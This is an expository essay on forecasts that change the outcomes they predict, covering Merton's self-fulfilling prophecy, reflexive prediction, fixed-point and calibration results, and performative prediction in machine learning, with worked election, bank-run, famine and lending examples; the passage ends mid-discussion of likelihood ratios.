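# When forecasts of human behaviour change the behaviour they forecast

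## What does it mean for a forecast to change what it forecasts?

A forecast about people can reach them and lead them to act differently. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), the essay that gave the effect its best-known name, points out that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. An economist's prediction that a bank will fail, however, may affect whether it does. Several disciplines study the effect under different names. Philosophers of science write about reflexive predictions, and machine-learning researchers about performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data it predicts. Karl Popper called it the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled an oracle's prophecy by trying to escape it (Lowe, 2018, *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*).

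Suppose a bank holds 100 million in deposits. It has lent 80 million to borrowers who are repaying on time and keeps 20 million in cash, which is enough for an ordinary week. On Monday an analyst predicts in a financial newsletter that the bank will fail by Friday. The analyst has misread the accounts, but depositors believe the prediction, and by Wednesday they have asked for 30 million. The bank cannot call in its loans that fast, and it fails. Now suppose a river authority forecasts that a flood will reach a town of 4,000 people on Thursday night and kill about 300 of them. The residents leave on Thursday morning, so when the flood comes that night as forecast, nobody dies.

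A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, as the newsletter's did, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely, as the authority's forecast of deaths did. The forecast of the water level was neither, because the residents could do nothing about the river. Whether "the flood forecast" was right therefore depends on which prediction is meant. Calling the forecast of deaths self-defeating is not a criticism, since the authority issued the warning in the hope that people would leave. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls this kind of influence "a feature, not a bug", because we predict disease in order to cure it and poverty in order to relieve it.

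Both definitions use the word "otherwise", so they depend on a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast or acted on it. For the town, that outcome is roughly 300 deaths. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because nobody ever observes the counterfactual outcome.

### From publication to outcome

A forecast can change its own outcome only if someone publishes it, an audience believes it, members of that audience have both a reason and the means to act, and their actions affect the outcome. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes the core of this sequence in three steps: X believes that Y is p; X therefore does b; because of b, Y becomes p. In a bank run, the first two steps repeat because each withdrawal gives the next depositor more reason to think the bank is insolvent.

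If any link is missing, the forecast does not affect whether it comes true. The bank would have stayed open if the analyst had kept the prediction private, and readers would have ignored the prediction if the newsletter had been known for false alarms. The strength of belief also matters. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that a fully believed price forecast leads to a different market price than a half-believed one, so a forecaster who wants to allow for the reaction must know how credible the forecast is.

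Depositors with full government insurance have little reason to queue. A resident of the river town with no car and nowhere to go may believe the warning and still be at home on Thursday night. Someone with 500 in savings can believe the newsletter and withdraw the full 500 without affecting the bank.

People's reasons for acting also determine whether a forecast makes itself more or less accurate. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits. If they hear that a road will be clear, they switch to it and fill it. Depositors are trackers, who withdraw their money if they expect others to withdraw theirs. A forecast therefore tends to fail in a population of hermits and come true in a population of trackers. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) adds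 a case in which the forecaster's own system helps make the forecast come true. When a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

### Who responds

In the bank and town examples, the forecast concerns the same people who react to it, but often these are different people. Donors who read a famine forecast may send grain to villagers who never hear of the forecast. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, gives the example of the snow leopard, which some decades ago many scientists expected to go extinct soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the animal off its list of endangered species. Harel treats this as a clear case of a self-defeating prediction. That is plausible, but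 a species can change category because of better counts as well as more animals, and Harel doesn't estimate what would have happened without the conservation work.

Harel also imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will strike the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the prediction and invents a technology that can. Merton thought that forecasts could change what they forecast only in human affairs. The asteroid example suggests that a forecast about anything can do so, but only if someone is able to act on it. If that person is a minister or a large donor, it may be enough for a handful of people to believe the forecast.

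Forecasters can also adjust a forecast before they publish it, to allow for how people will react. A river authority that expects half the town to ignore a moderate warning may issue an alarming one. An economist who expects farmers to overreact to news of a glut may publish a smaller glut than the figures support. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) describes the regress that can follow, in which the forecaster adjusts the public forecast to allow for the reaction, people react to the adjusted forecast and falsify that as well, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani had used a fixed-point theorem in 1954 to show when the regress can stop. Adjusting the forecast also means that the published version is no longer the forecaster's honest opinion, so a later tally of hits and misses does not measure how good that opinion was.

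### Morgenstern, Merton and Buck

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought this problem was fatal to economic forecasting. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) describes the book he published on the subject in Austria in 1928. Morgenstern argued that an economy is too complex to show the regular patterns that forecasters at the Harvard Economic Service were looking for. His deeper objection was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared forecasting to Sherlock Holmes's pursuit of Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. The guessing gets harder with more than two people, as in any real economy.

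This proves less than Morgenstern wanted. Holmes and Moriarty are opponents, so Moriarty gains by doing whatever Holmes does not expect. But depositors who believe a forecast that their bank will fail make it come true by withdrawing their money. The argument shows that people's reactions can make a forecast wrong, but not how often this happens.

Merton took up the opposite direction twenty years later, with a parable about the Last National Bank, which was flourishing in 1932 until a rumour that it was insolvent made it so. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that prompts behaviour which makes the belief come true. The initial falsity was essential to Merton's complaint, because the prophet can then cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along, which produces what Merton called a "reign of error". Merton mentioned the reverse case, the "suicidal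 prophecy", in a footnote.

Merton's real concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, and the excluded workers, with few other jobs open to them, took work from employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries whose unions admitted Black members. He gave no figures, but this is the right kind of comparison. The essay's other example is weaker. White Americans believed Black Americans to be intellectually inferior, gave them worse schools, and then cited the results as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief rationalised hatred and fear more than it caused anything, and asks whether white people who changed their minds about Black children's ability would have paid for equal schools. If they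 would not have, the belief did not cause the unequal schooling, though the harm was real.

Biggs also finds the requirement of initial falsity hard to apply. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, there may be no fact about whether it was violent beforehand. One can still ask whether the crowd would have dispersed if the police had held off, so Biggs speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. Biggs adds the condition that at least some of those involved must misunderstand what is happening and think their belief merely reflected the facts. That seems too narrow for forecasts. A depositor may know that the bank is sound but that the queue outside will make it fail, and join the queue for that reason.

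In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck brought both directions under one heading. Buck's standard example, which Harel quotes, is an agricultural economist who foresees an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, so many of them that the glut never comes and the price perhaps even rises. Buck called a prediction reflexive on four conditions:

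1. It would have had a different truth-value if its publicity had been different, for instance if the economist had kept it private.
2. The actors needed that publicity in order to form the beliefs that moved them.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about the publicity or its consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, called the appeal to abnormality "perceptive and sound". Requiring abnormality excludes the many statements that have a slight, routine effect on events. Taken strictly, though, the requirement would also exclude the flood warning, since everyone concerned expected people to leave.

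### From truth to probability

Later philosophers simplified Buck's account, and by the mid-1970s most held that a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates and spreads it helps cause it to come true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argued that this definition in effect requires publication to be enough to make a true prediction false or a false one true, and that hardly any prediction in the social sciences could meet this requirement.

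Kopec's example is an election between Smith and Jones. Smith leads by nine among voters who have made up their minds, and ten more voters will each decide by tossing a coin. If nobody publishes a forecast, Jones wins only if all ten tosses go his way, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Suppose instead that an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Jones then leads by nine, and Smith needs all ten tosses. The announcement has raised Jones's chance of winning from about 0.1 per cent to about 99.9 per cent. But it has not guaranteed a different result, since Jones might have won without it and Smith might still win, so it does not count as self-fulfilling on the older definition.

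Kopec keeps the old notion under the name "strongly reflexive" and adds a wider class of "weakly reflexive" predictions, those whose publication changes the probability of the predicted event. This has two clear advantages. It allows for chance, and it makes the effect a matter of degree, so that one can ask how much a poll shifted a race instead of whether it decided it. It also does away with Merton's falsity requirement, since a bank that really had a 30 per cent chance of failing can still be driven to 90. (Kopec's main purpose was to show that such effects change what a successful prediction proves about the theory behind it.)

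Probability is an awkward measure when the forecast is a quantity. Lowe imagines an experiment in which some participants hear a prediction that people will contribute nothing to a shared fund. Those who hear it contribute 20 per cent of their money, and the others contribute about 50 per cent. The prediction brings contributions much closer to zero, but the chance that everyone gives nothing barely rises above zero, so the effect is tiny on Kopec's measure. For forecasts of prices, turnout or refugee numbers, it makes more sense to measure how far publication moved the figure and in which direction.

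### The 2026 reactivity account

Harel's paper, in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, changes the definition more thoroughly. Harel treats being self-defeating as a relation between a theory, the predictions people deduce from it, and the agents who believe them, rather than as a property of a prediction. In the wheat case, an economist tests a theory privately for a time, and its price predictions come out true. After the economist publishes, growers come to believe the next prediction and plant less because they believe it, and the smaller crop is enough to make the prediction false. The theory is then self-defeating relative to those predictions and those growers. The definition of a self-fulfilling theory is the same, with "true" and "false" swapped.

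The revised definition requires the agents to believe a forecast's content, whether or not the forecast is public. Growers may work out next year's price for themselves from a published theory, and they may ignore a published price they distrust. The definition also excludes cases in which a forecast affects its own outcome without anyone reacting to it. For example, a scholar who predicts how many papers the open journals in a field will carry may make the prediction true by publishing it in one of them, which adds one to the count.

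Harel also replaces the counterfactual with a comparison over time. Scientists cannot observe what would have happened without the forecast, but they can check whether the theory's predictions held before people believed it and failed afterwards. This is a useful screening test, because if the theory was already failing, there is less reason to blame the growers. But it cannot replace the counterfactual. A drought in the second year would also push up the price, and saying that the growers' reaction, rather than the drought, was enough to falsify the prediction is still a claim about what would have happened without the reaction. Many of the most important forecasts, such as those of a particular famine or election, also have no comparable earlier period.

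Harel then sorts self-defeating reactions by whether anyone could have predicted them and whether the people reacting wanted the forecast to fail. Growers who switch crops for profit react "weakly", which means their reaction is predictable and they don't intend to make the forecast fail. The asteroid engineer's invention is a "strong" reaction, one that nobody could have foreseen. A "vicious" reaction is meant to make the forecast fail. Harel's example is imaginary growers who deliberately underproduce to discredit a ministry economist and get a controlled price raised. Harel suggests that some real shortages under price caps arise this way, but concedes that firms would hide it and that other explanations remain possible.

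### Conditional forecasts and calibration

The river authority could have avoided looking wrong by publishing a conditional forecast, which states what will happen if people do or do not take a particular action: "If nobody leaves, about 300 people will die." The evacuation does not refute that forecast, but it can't be checked directly because the condition was never met. It may be just as effective as the unconditional forecast at getting people to leave.

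The usual check for forecasts that come with probabilities is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given any particular probability happen about that often. For example, it should rain on about 30 of every 100 days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Calibration does not show why the events happened. Perdomo notes that someone who sees only the data from a calibrated predictor might conclude that it has no influence on events and is simply very good. If an analyst gives each of ten sound banks a 90 per cent chance of failing, and readers then start runs that break nine of them, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated even though they caused all nine failures.

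## Can a published forecast be correct if people react to it?

Morgenstern thought that any widely accepted economic forecast would set off reactions that made it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a market whose suppliers hear a price forecast. In a paper published the same year, the social scientist Herbert Simon considered an election whose voters hear a forecast of the result. But both papers concluded that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast will come true even though everybody has heard and reacted to it.

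The argument uses a reaction function R, which gives the outcome R(p) that follows if a forecast p is published. Grunberg and Modigliani called a forecast private if the forecaster keeps it secret and public if everyone hears it. To be correct, a private forecast only has to match what would happen anyway, while a public forecast has to match R(p), which may change when p changes. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the outcome it produces, so that R(p) = p.

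### The fixed-point argument

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil and a square. The horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the outcome, both from 0 to 1. A diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks where forecast and outcome are equal. A dot anywhere on the left edge represents the outcome after a forecast of 0, and a dot anywhere on the right edge represents the outcome after a forecast of 1. Any line that joins the dots without the pencil lifting or leaving the square has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

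The gap R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then by the intermediate value theorem the gap must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. A forecast of several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties, needs a more general result called Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used.

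The outcome also has to lie within a bounded range. Vote shares and probabilities do so by definition, but prices may not. If buyers always pay one dollar more than the forecast, no forecast is right. Continuity looks more doubtful, since a real vote share can only move in steps of whole votes. This makes little difference in a large electorate. If the outcome never jumps by more than one vote in a million, some forecast will be right to within one vote in a million.

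Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". In other words, someone who knows enough to forecast correctly in secret should be able to forecast correctly in public too. This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which proves that a correct public forecast exists but gives the forecaster no way to find it.

### An election with an underdog effect

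Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that some voters move away from whichever candidate a forecast shows ahead. The candidate's share after a published forecast p is

R(p) = 0.60 − 0.3(p − 0.5).

The slope of −0.3, invented for illustration, means that each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's result by 0.3 points. A forecast of a tie has no effect, so R(0.5) is 60 per cent, which the candidate would have got without a forecast.

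If the pollster publishes the private forecast of 60 per cent, the candidate gets 57 per cent, and the pollster is wrong by three points. The self-consistent forecast is the value of p for which R(p) = p, where R(p) is the candidate's vote share after the pollster publishes p. Here R(p) = 0.75 − 0.3p, so 1.3p = 0.75 and p is about 0.577. If the pollster publishes 57.7 per cent, some voters desert the candidate, who then gets 57.7 per cent.

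If the same election could be held repeatedly, a pollster who did not know the formula could still find the correct forecast by trial and error. The pollster would publish a forecast, see the result, and publish that result as the next forecast. The table shows what happens with the slope of −0.3 and with a much stronger reaction, a slope of −1.2.

| Round | Published (slope −0.3) | Result | Published (slope −1.2) | Result |
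|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 48.0 | 62.4 |
| 3 | 57.9 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 45.1 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 57.7 | 45.1 | 65.9 |

With the weaker reaction, each round of correction multiplies the error by 0.3, so the forecasts approach 57.7 per cent. With the stronger reaction, each round multiplies the error by 1.2, so the forecasts swing further away. A self-consistent forecast still exists, at about 54.5 per cent, but repeated correction moves away from it. Correction converges only if the slope's absolute value is less than 1.

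The stronger reaction also changes who wins. The candidate loses after a forecast of 60 per cent and wins after a forecast of 48 per cent. The pollster can avoid this by publishing the right self-consistent forecast. If a forecast of a tie leaves voters unmoved, at least one correct forecast predicts a win for the candidate who would have won without a forecast. This is because the curve is above the diagonal at 0.5 and cannot be above it at 1, so it must cross in between.

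### What the forecaster has to know

Real elections don't repeat under identical conditions, so a pollster would have to know the reaction function in advance, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Suppose the pollster publishes 57.7 per cent but voters trust the forecast only half as much as expected, making the slope −0.15. The candidate then gets 58.8 per cent. This error of about one point is smaller than the three-point error from ignoring the reaction, and ordinary polling error could easily hide it. But badly misjudging the slope could produce a larger error than ignoring the reaction.

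In markets, a small forecast error can have a longer-lasting effect. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 paper by Rothschild about a "cobweb" market, in which growers choose how much to plant before they know the price. If the published forecast is exactly the self-consistent price, and the market is stable, the price swings around that level by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles. If the forecast is off, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether growers believe the forecast fully or partly.

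In Palacio-Vera's own model, unlike the 1954 models, people can revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough of them are hermits, like drivers avoiding busy roads, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. The drivers learn from last week's jam as well as from the forecast, so traffic tends to settle at the same level however much they believe the forecast.

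Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy whose members trade while uncertain about the economy itself. There, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result for one market therefore does not automatically extend to a whole economy.

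### More than one correct forecast

More than one forecast can be correct when people react to what is published. Suppose depositors hear a published probability that their bank will fail. If the figure is 20 per cent or less, they stay calm and the true chance of failure is 5 per cent. As the figure rises from 20 to 80 per cent, withdrawals increase and the true chance rises in a straight line from 5 to 95 per cent. It stays at 95 per cent for any higher figure. A published forecast of 5, 50 or 95 per cent would therefore match the true chance of failure.

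Forecasts of a 95 per cent and a 5 per cent chance that the same bank will fail, published in the same week, can both be correct, but the higher one makes the bank likely to fail. A forecast of 50 per cent is also correct, but it is unstable because each point added to the forecast near 50 raises the true chance by about 1.5 points. If the analyst publishes 55 per cent, the true chance becomes 57.5, and repeatedly correcting the forecast leads to 95. Starting from 45, the same procedure leads to 5. Repeated correction therefore produces a correct forecast, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

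This happens because depositors are trackers. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. The forecaster doesn't need to understand the bank. Merton made a similar complaint, that an accurate record can make a prophet seem to have been right when his prophecy caused the outcome.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses a similar problem in medicine, where models estimate how likely a patient is to die. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, as the model predicted. A hospital that compared the predictions only with the deaths would find the model accurate, even if some of those patients could have lived with treatment.

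### When no single forecast is correct

Suppose donors send food aid to a region if the published probability of famine is at least 0.5, and not otherwise. The probability of famine is 0.1 with aid and 0.8 without it. If an agency publishes 0.8, donors send aid and the true probability is 0.1. If it publishes 0.1, they send no aid and the true probability is 0.8. No other forecast can be correct either, because the true probability is always 0.1 or 0.8.

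On the graph, the reaction function is flat at 0.8 across the left half of the square and flat at 0.1 across the right half. The diagonal passes through the gap between the two lines, so no forecast is self-consistent. If the forecast is repeatedly corrected, it alternates between 0.8 and 0.1 forever. Continuity matters here because the jump goes downwards. If a high forecast made the outcome jump upwards, as it might in a bank run, some self-consistent forecast would still exist.

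The agency could ask donors to respond gradually. If the probability of famine fell in a straight line from 0.8 at a published figure of 0.4 to 0.1 at a published figure of 0.6, a forecast of about 0.49 would be self-consistent. But the line would have a slope of −3.5, so if the agency repeatedly corrected its forecast, the figure would still swing between 0.1 and 0.8 unless it started at exactly the self-consistent value. A simpler option is to publish a conditional forecast of 80 per cent without aid and 10 per cent with it. Both numbers are right regardless of what the agency publishes.

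Thresholds like this one are common outside famine relief. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed cut-off. A student just below the cut-off gets help that a nearly identical student just above it does not.

### Calibration over many rounds

An agency that publishes a forecast every season can try to make its forecasts match the outcomes over the long run, which is a weaker goal than being right each time. It can do this whatever the outcomes are, and the weakest version of the goal is almost trivial to meet.

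*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) begins with the goal that the average forecast should equal the average outcome. Suppose an agency forecasts famine each season, with 1 for a famine and 0 for no famine. It publishes 0 in the first season and the previous season's outcome in each later season. After T seasons, the sum of the forecasts equals the sum of the outcomes except the last, so the two averages differ by at most 1/T. This holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.

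However, the rule works very badly in the aid example. After a season without famine, the agency publishes 0, no aid comes, and famine follows with probability 0.8. After a famine, it publishes 1, aid comes, and famine is unlikely. In the long run, famine occurs in about 47 per cent of seasons and the forecasts average 47 per cent, as guaranteed, but about 85 per cent of the individual forecasts are wrong.

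Calibration is more demanding because forecasts must match observed frequencies separately for each published figure. No fixed rule can guarantee it. If it rains on all the days when the forecast chance of rain is below 50 per cent, and on no others, every forecast is far off. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits the general proof to Oakes and Dawid. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who picks partly at random can guarantee calibration, whatever the weather.

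*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated even against an opponent. The proof uses a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker who tries to make the forecasts miscalibrated. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, he could announce the chance of rain it implied. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game of pure conflict, a player who may randomise can do as well without knowing the opponent's strategy as with it. So there is a single randomised strategy that works against every rainmaker. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, or 1,000 days for an error of 0.1.

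Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a simple way to choose the forecasts. Suppose the forecaster has said "40 per cent" on ten days, of which six were rainy, two more than forecast. He has said "50 per cent" on another ten days, of which four were rainy, one fewer than forecast. Today he says "40 per cent" with probability 1/3 and "50 per cent" with probability 2/3, in inverse proportion to the two past errors. Whatever the weather, today's error will then tend to offset the old ones or add only slightly to them. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster offsets past errors without predicting anything.

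The guarantee does not extend to published forecasts, because it assumes that the rainmaker knows the probability of the forecaster choosing each number but not which number he will draw. Donors react to the number itself. Famine occurs in 80 per cent of the seasons in which the agency publishes exactly 0.49, but in only 10 per cent of those in which it publishes exactly 0.50. Randomising the forecast cannot change this. Foster and Hart avoid the problem by grouping nearby forecasts together before comparing them with the outcomes. A forecaster can guarantee calibration in this looser sense without randomising, even if everyone sees each forecast before acting.

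To be calibrated, the famine agency has to publish a figure just under 0.5 in four seasons out of seven and exactly 0.5 in the other three. Over 700 seasons, 400 go without aid and have 320 famines, while 300 get aid and have 30. Famines therefore occur in 350 seasons, or half of them, so "about 50 per cent" is a calibrated forecast. If the agency had published 0.5 every time, there would have been only 70 famines. To stay calibrated, it has to let donors withhold aid in most seasons so that there are enough famines to match its forecasts.

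Even when nobody reacts to the forecasts, methods that correct past errors may not produce useful ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes in its discussion of calibration that these methods often just converge to base rates. If it rains on 30 per cent of days in a place, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain there every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

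### Models that change their own data

A machine-learning model makes forecasts about thousands of people at once, and its owner can retrain it on new data every month. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) adapted the old question to this setting in the paper that introduced performative prediction. They describe the problem with four ingredients:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.
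- z is one data point, such as a borrower's income and whether the borrower repaid.
- D(θ) is the distribution of data points that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. It plays the part of the reaction function.
- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on z.

The performative risk PR(θ) is the average loss ℓ(z; θ) when z is drawn from D(θ). θ appears twice because the model changes the data used to judge it. In ordinary machine learning, the data distribution is fixed and only the loss depends on θ.

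The "best model" could then mean two things. A model is performatively stable if it produces data on which no other model has a lower average loss. Retraining it on those data could therefore give the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on the data it would itself produce.

A small example, adapted from the biased-coin example in the 2020 paper, shows the difference. A lender scores two equally large groups of borrowers. The score is the published chance of repayment, which is 0.5 + θ for group A and 0.5 − θ for group B. Borrowers with better scores get lower interest rates, which makes it easier to repay, so the true repayment rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ for A and 0.3 − 0.2θ for B. The loss is the squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

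The stable model has θ = 0.25. It gives the groups scores of 75 and 25 per cent, which are exactly the rates at which they repay, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. Its scores are 83 and 17 per cent, while the true repayment rates are 77 and 23 per cent, so it exaggerates the difference between the groups. Its average squared error is still lower, at about 0.1833, because the exaggerated scores push both groups towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Group B is charged higher interest rates and defaults more often than under the stable model.

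Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing the loss "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the model to people as they currently are, and steering moves people to where the model fits better. Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that the owner can test for stability with data from the model already in use. To confirm optimality, the owner would have to know how well every other possible model would do on the data that model would itself produce.

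The famine example has an optimal forecast, although it has no stable one. If the agency must publish the same number every season and wants the lowest expected squared error, it should publish 0.5. Its expected squared error is then 0.25, compared with 0.58 if it publishes 0.8 and 0.65 if it publishes 0.1. When it publishes 0.5, donors send the aid and famine occurs in only one season out of ten, so the forecast is badly calibrated. It is still the most accurate forecast available by this measure, and it also saves the most people. That is partly luck, because it depends on which side of the threshold brings the aid.

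#### When retraining settles down

Owners usually respond to changing data by retraining, which is the repeated correction of the election example on a larger scale. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how strongly people react: if the model's parameters θ change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε units. This movement is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance the data points must shift to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as θ changes, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply as θ moves away from its best value. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks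 towards zero if that ratio is below 1.

For a forecast of a single number with squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition becomes ε < 1. In the election example ε is 0.3, the size of the slope. In the famine example no finite ε is large enough, because moving the forecast across 0.5, by however little, changes the probability of famine by 0.7. For each assumption, the 2020 paper gives an example in which it fails and retraining never settles, so the condition can't be weakened in general. If people react only weakly, the same assumptions and a limit on how fast the loss changes with the data also keep the stable and optimal models close together.

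Using old data can help forecasts converge. In the election with a slope of −1.2, if the pollster publishes the average of the last forecast and the last result instead of the last result alone, the forecasts are 60, 54, 54.6 and 54.5 per cent, the last of which is the self-consistent value. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to whole models by retraining on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one. The researchers prove that this method reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone, and they found that it converged faster on several benchmarks.

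All these results assume that D(θ) is fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Real borrowers and voters remember earlier forecasts, and may stop believing a forecaster who has been wrong three times in a row. The experiments don't settle how much this matters. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records, but they simulated the borrowers' reactions with a formula. The theory describes what would follow from a given ε, but researchers still have to measure ε.

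### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

In 2025, Perdomo removed the condition on ε for cases in which the forecast affects only the outcome, and not the other facts about a person that the model uses. The outcome must still lie in a bounded range, but it may jump at a threshold or respond to the forecast in any other way. The method runs a sequential procedure like those above for n rounds, keeps the n forecasting rules it produces, and picks one at random for each new person. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction function in advance, but must see the outcomes that follow from the forecasts.

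This is a stronger answer to Morgenstern than the one from 1954, since it does not assume continuity and includes a practical method. But Perdomo also shows that the forecasts it produces can be worthless. Suppose an event has probability p + 0.01 after a published forecast p of 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 after any higher forecast. No single forecast is self-consistent, because the event's probability always differs from the forecast by one percentage point. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it is calibrated if nearby forecasts are grouped together. But the forecast is always about a half, as is the event's probability, so the forecasts explain none of the variation in the outcomes. Their average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible for any forecast in this example.

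If the forecaster publishes 0 instead, the event's probability is only 0.01 and the average squared error falls to 0.01. Perdomo invented this reaction function, so the result doesn't show that real calibrated forecasts are often this poor, but it does show that calibration is too weak a standard where forecasts have effects. Squared error is not a safe replacement, because publishing 1 makes the event 99 per cent likely and also gives an error of 0.01. If the event is a death or a default, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that makes it unlikely.

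## How can anyone tell whether a forecast changed the outcome?

Donors who send food aid rely on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), in which committees of analysts rate hunger in an area from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5 (famine). If the analysts warn of a crisis and donors respond in time to prevent it, the warning looks mistaken. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, the agricultural economist Hope Michelson said of these assessments that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong". "Always" is too strong, because aid may prevent a crisis in some places and not others, but partial success is also hard to recognise.

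### One hundred districts

Suppose an agency forecasts that 100 districts will reach emergency (IPC phase 4). Donors send aid to all 100, and 35 reach emergency anyway. Perhaps the forecast was right about every district and the aid kept 65 of them out of emergency, or perhaps only 35 were ever heading for emergency and the aid made no difference.

| | Rescue world | False-alarm world |
|---|---|---|
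| Districts forecast to reach emergency | 100 | 100 |
| Districts that reached it | 35 | 35 |
| Share of forecasts that came true | 35% | 35% |
| Districts that would have reached it without the warning | 100 | 35 |
| Districts rescued | 65 | 0 |

The first three rows are identical, and nobody can observe the last two. Many other scenarios fit the same record. If N districts would have reached emergency without the warning, the warning and the aid together prevented a net N − 35 emergencies. If N is 70, they prevented 35. N could even be 20 if traders read the forecast and hoarded grain, and the warning would then have caused a net 15 emergencies.

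The 65 districts that escaped emergency therefore prove neither that the warning worked nor that the agency exaggerated, because either could explain them. Published accuracy figures for famine projections have the same limitation. A very high hit rate would be more informative. If 95 of the 100 districts had reached emergency, the warning could have kept at most five out of it, though it might still have saved lives in the other 95.

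*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, describes the same ambiguity in elections. A market gives candidate A an 85 per cent chance, and B wins. The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have changed the result by keeping A's supporters at home and bringing B's out. (It may also have been right, since an event with an 85 per cent chance fails to happen 15 times in 100.) The paper concludes that separating error from feedback requires a counterfactual "that does not exist in observational data". That is true of a single election, but with many cases researchers can sometimes estimate the counterfactual from similar cases in which people saw a different forecast or none.

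### What a fulfilled prediction proves

Scientists usually count a successful prediction in favour of the theory behind it. Kopec shows that publishing the prediction can weaken, reverse or strengthen this evidence. Kopec uses the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the observed outcome if the theory is true divided by its chance if the theory is false. A ratio above 1 supports the theory, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the outcome is no evidence either way.

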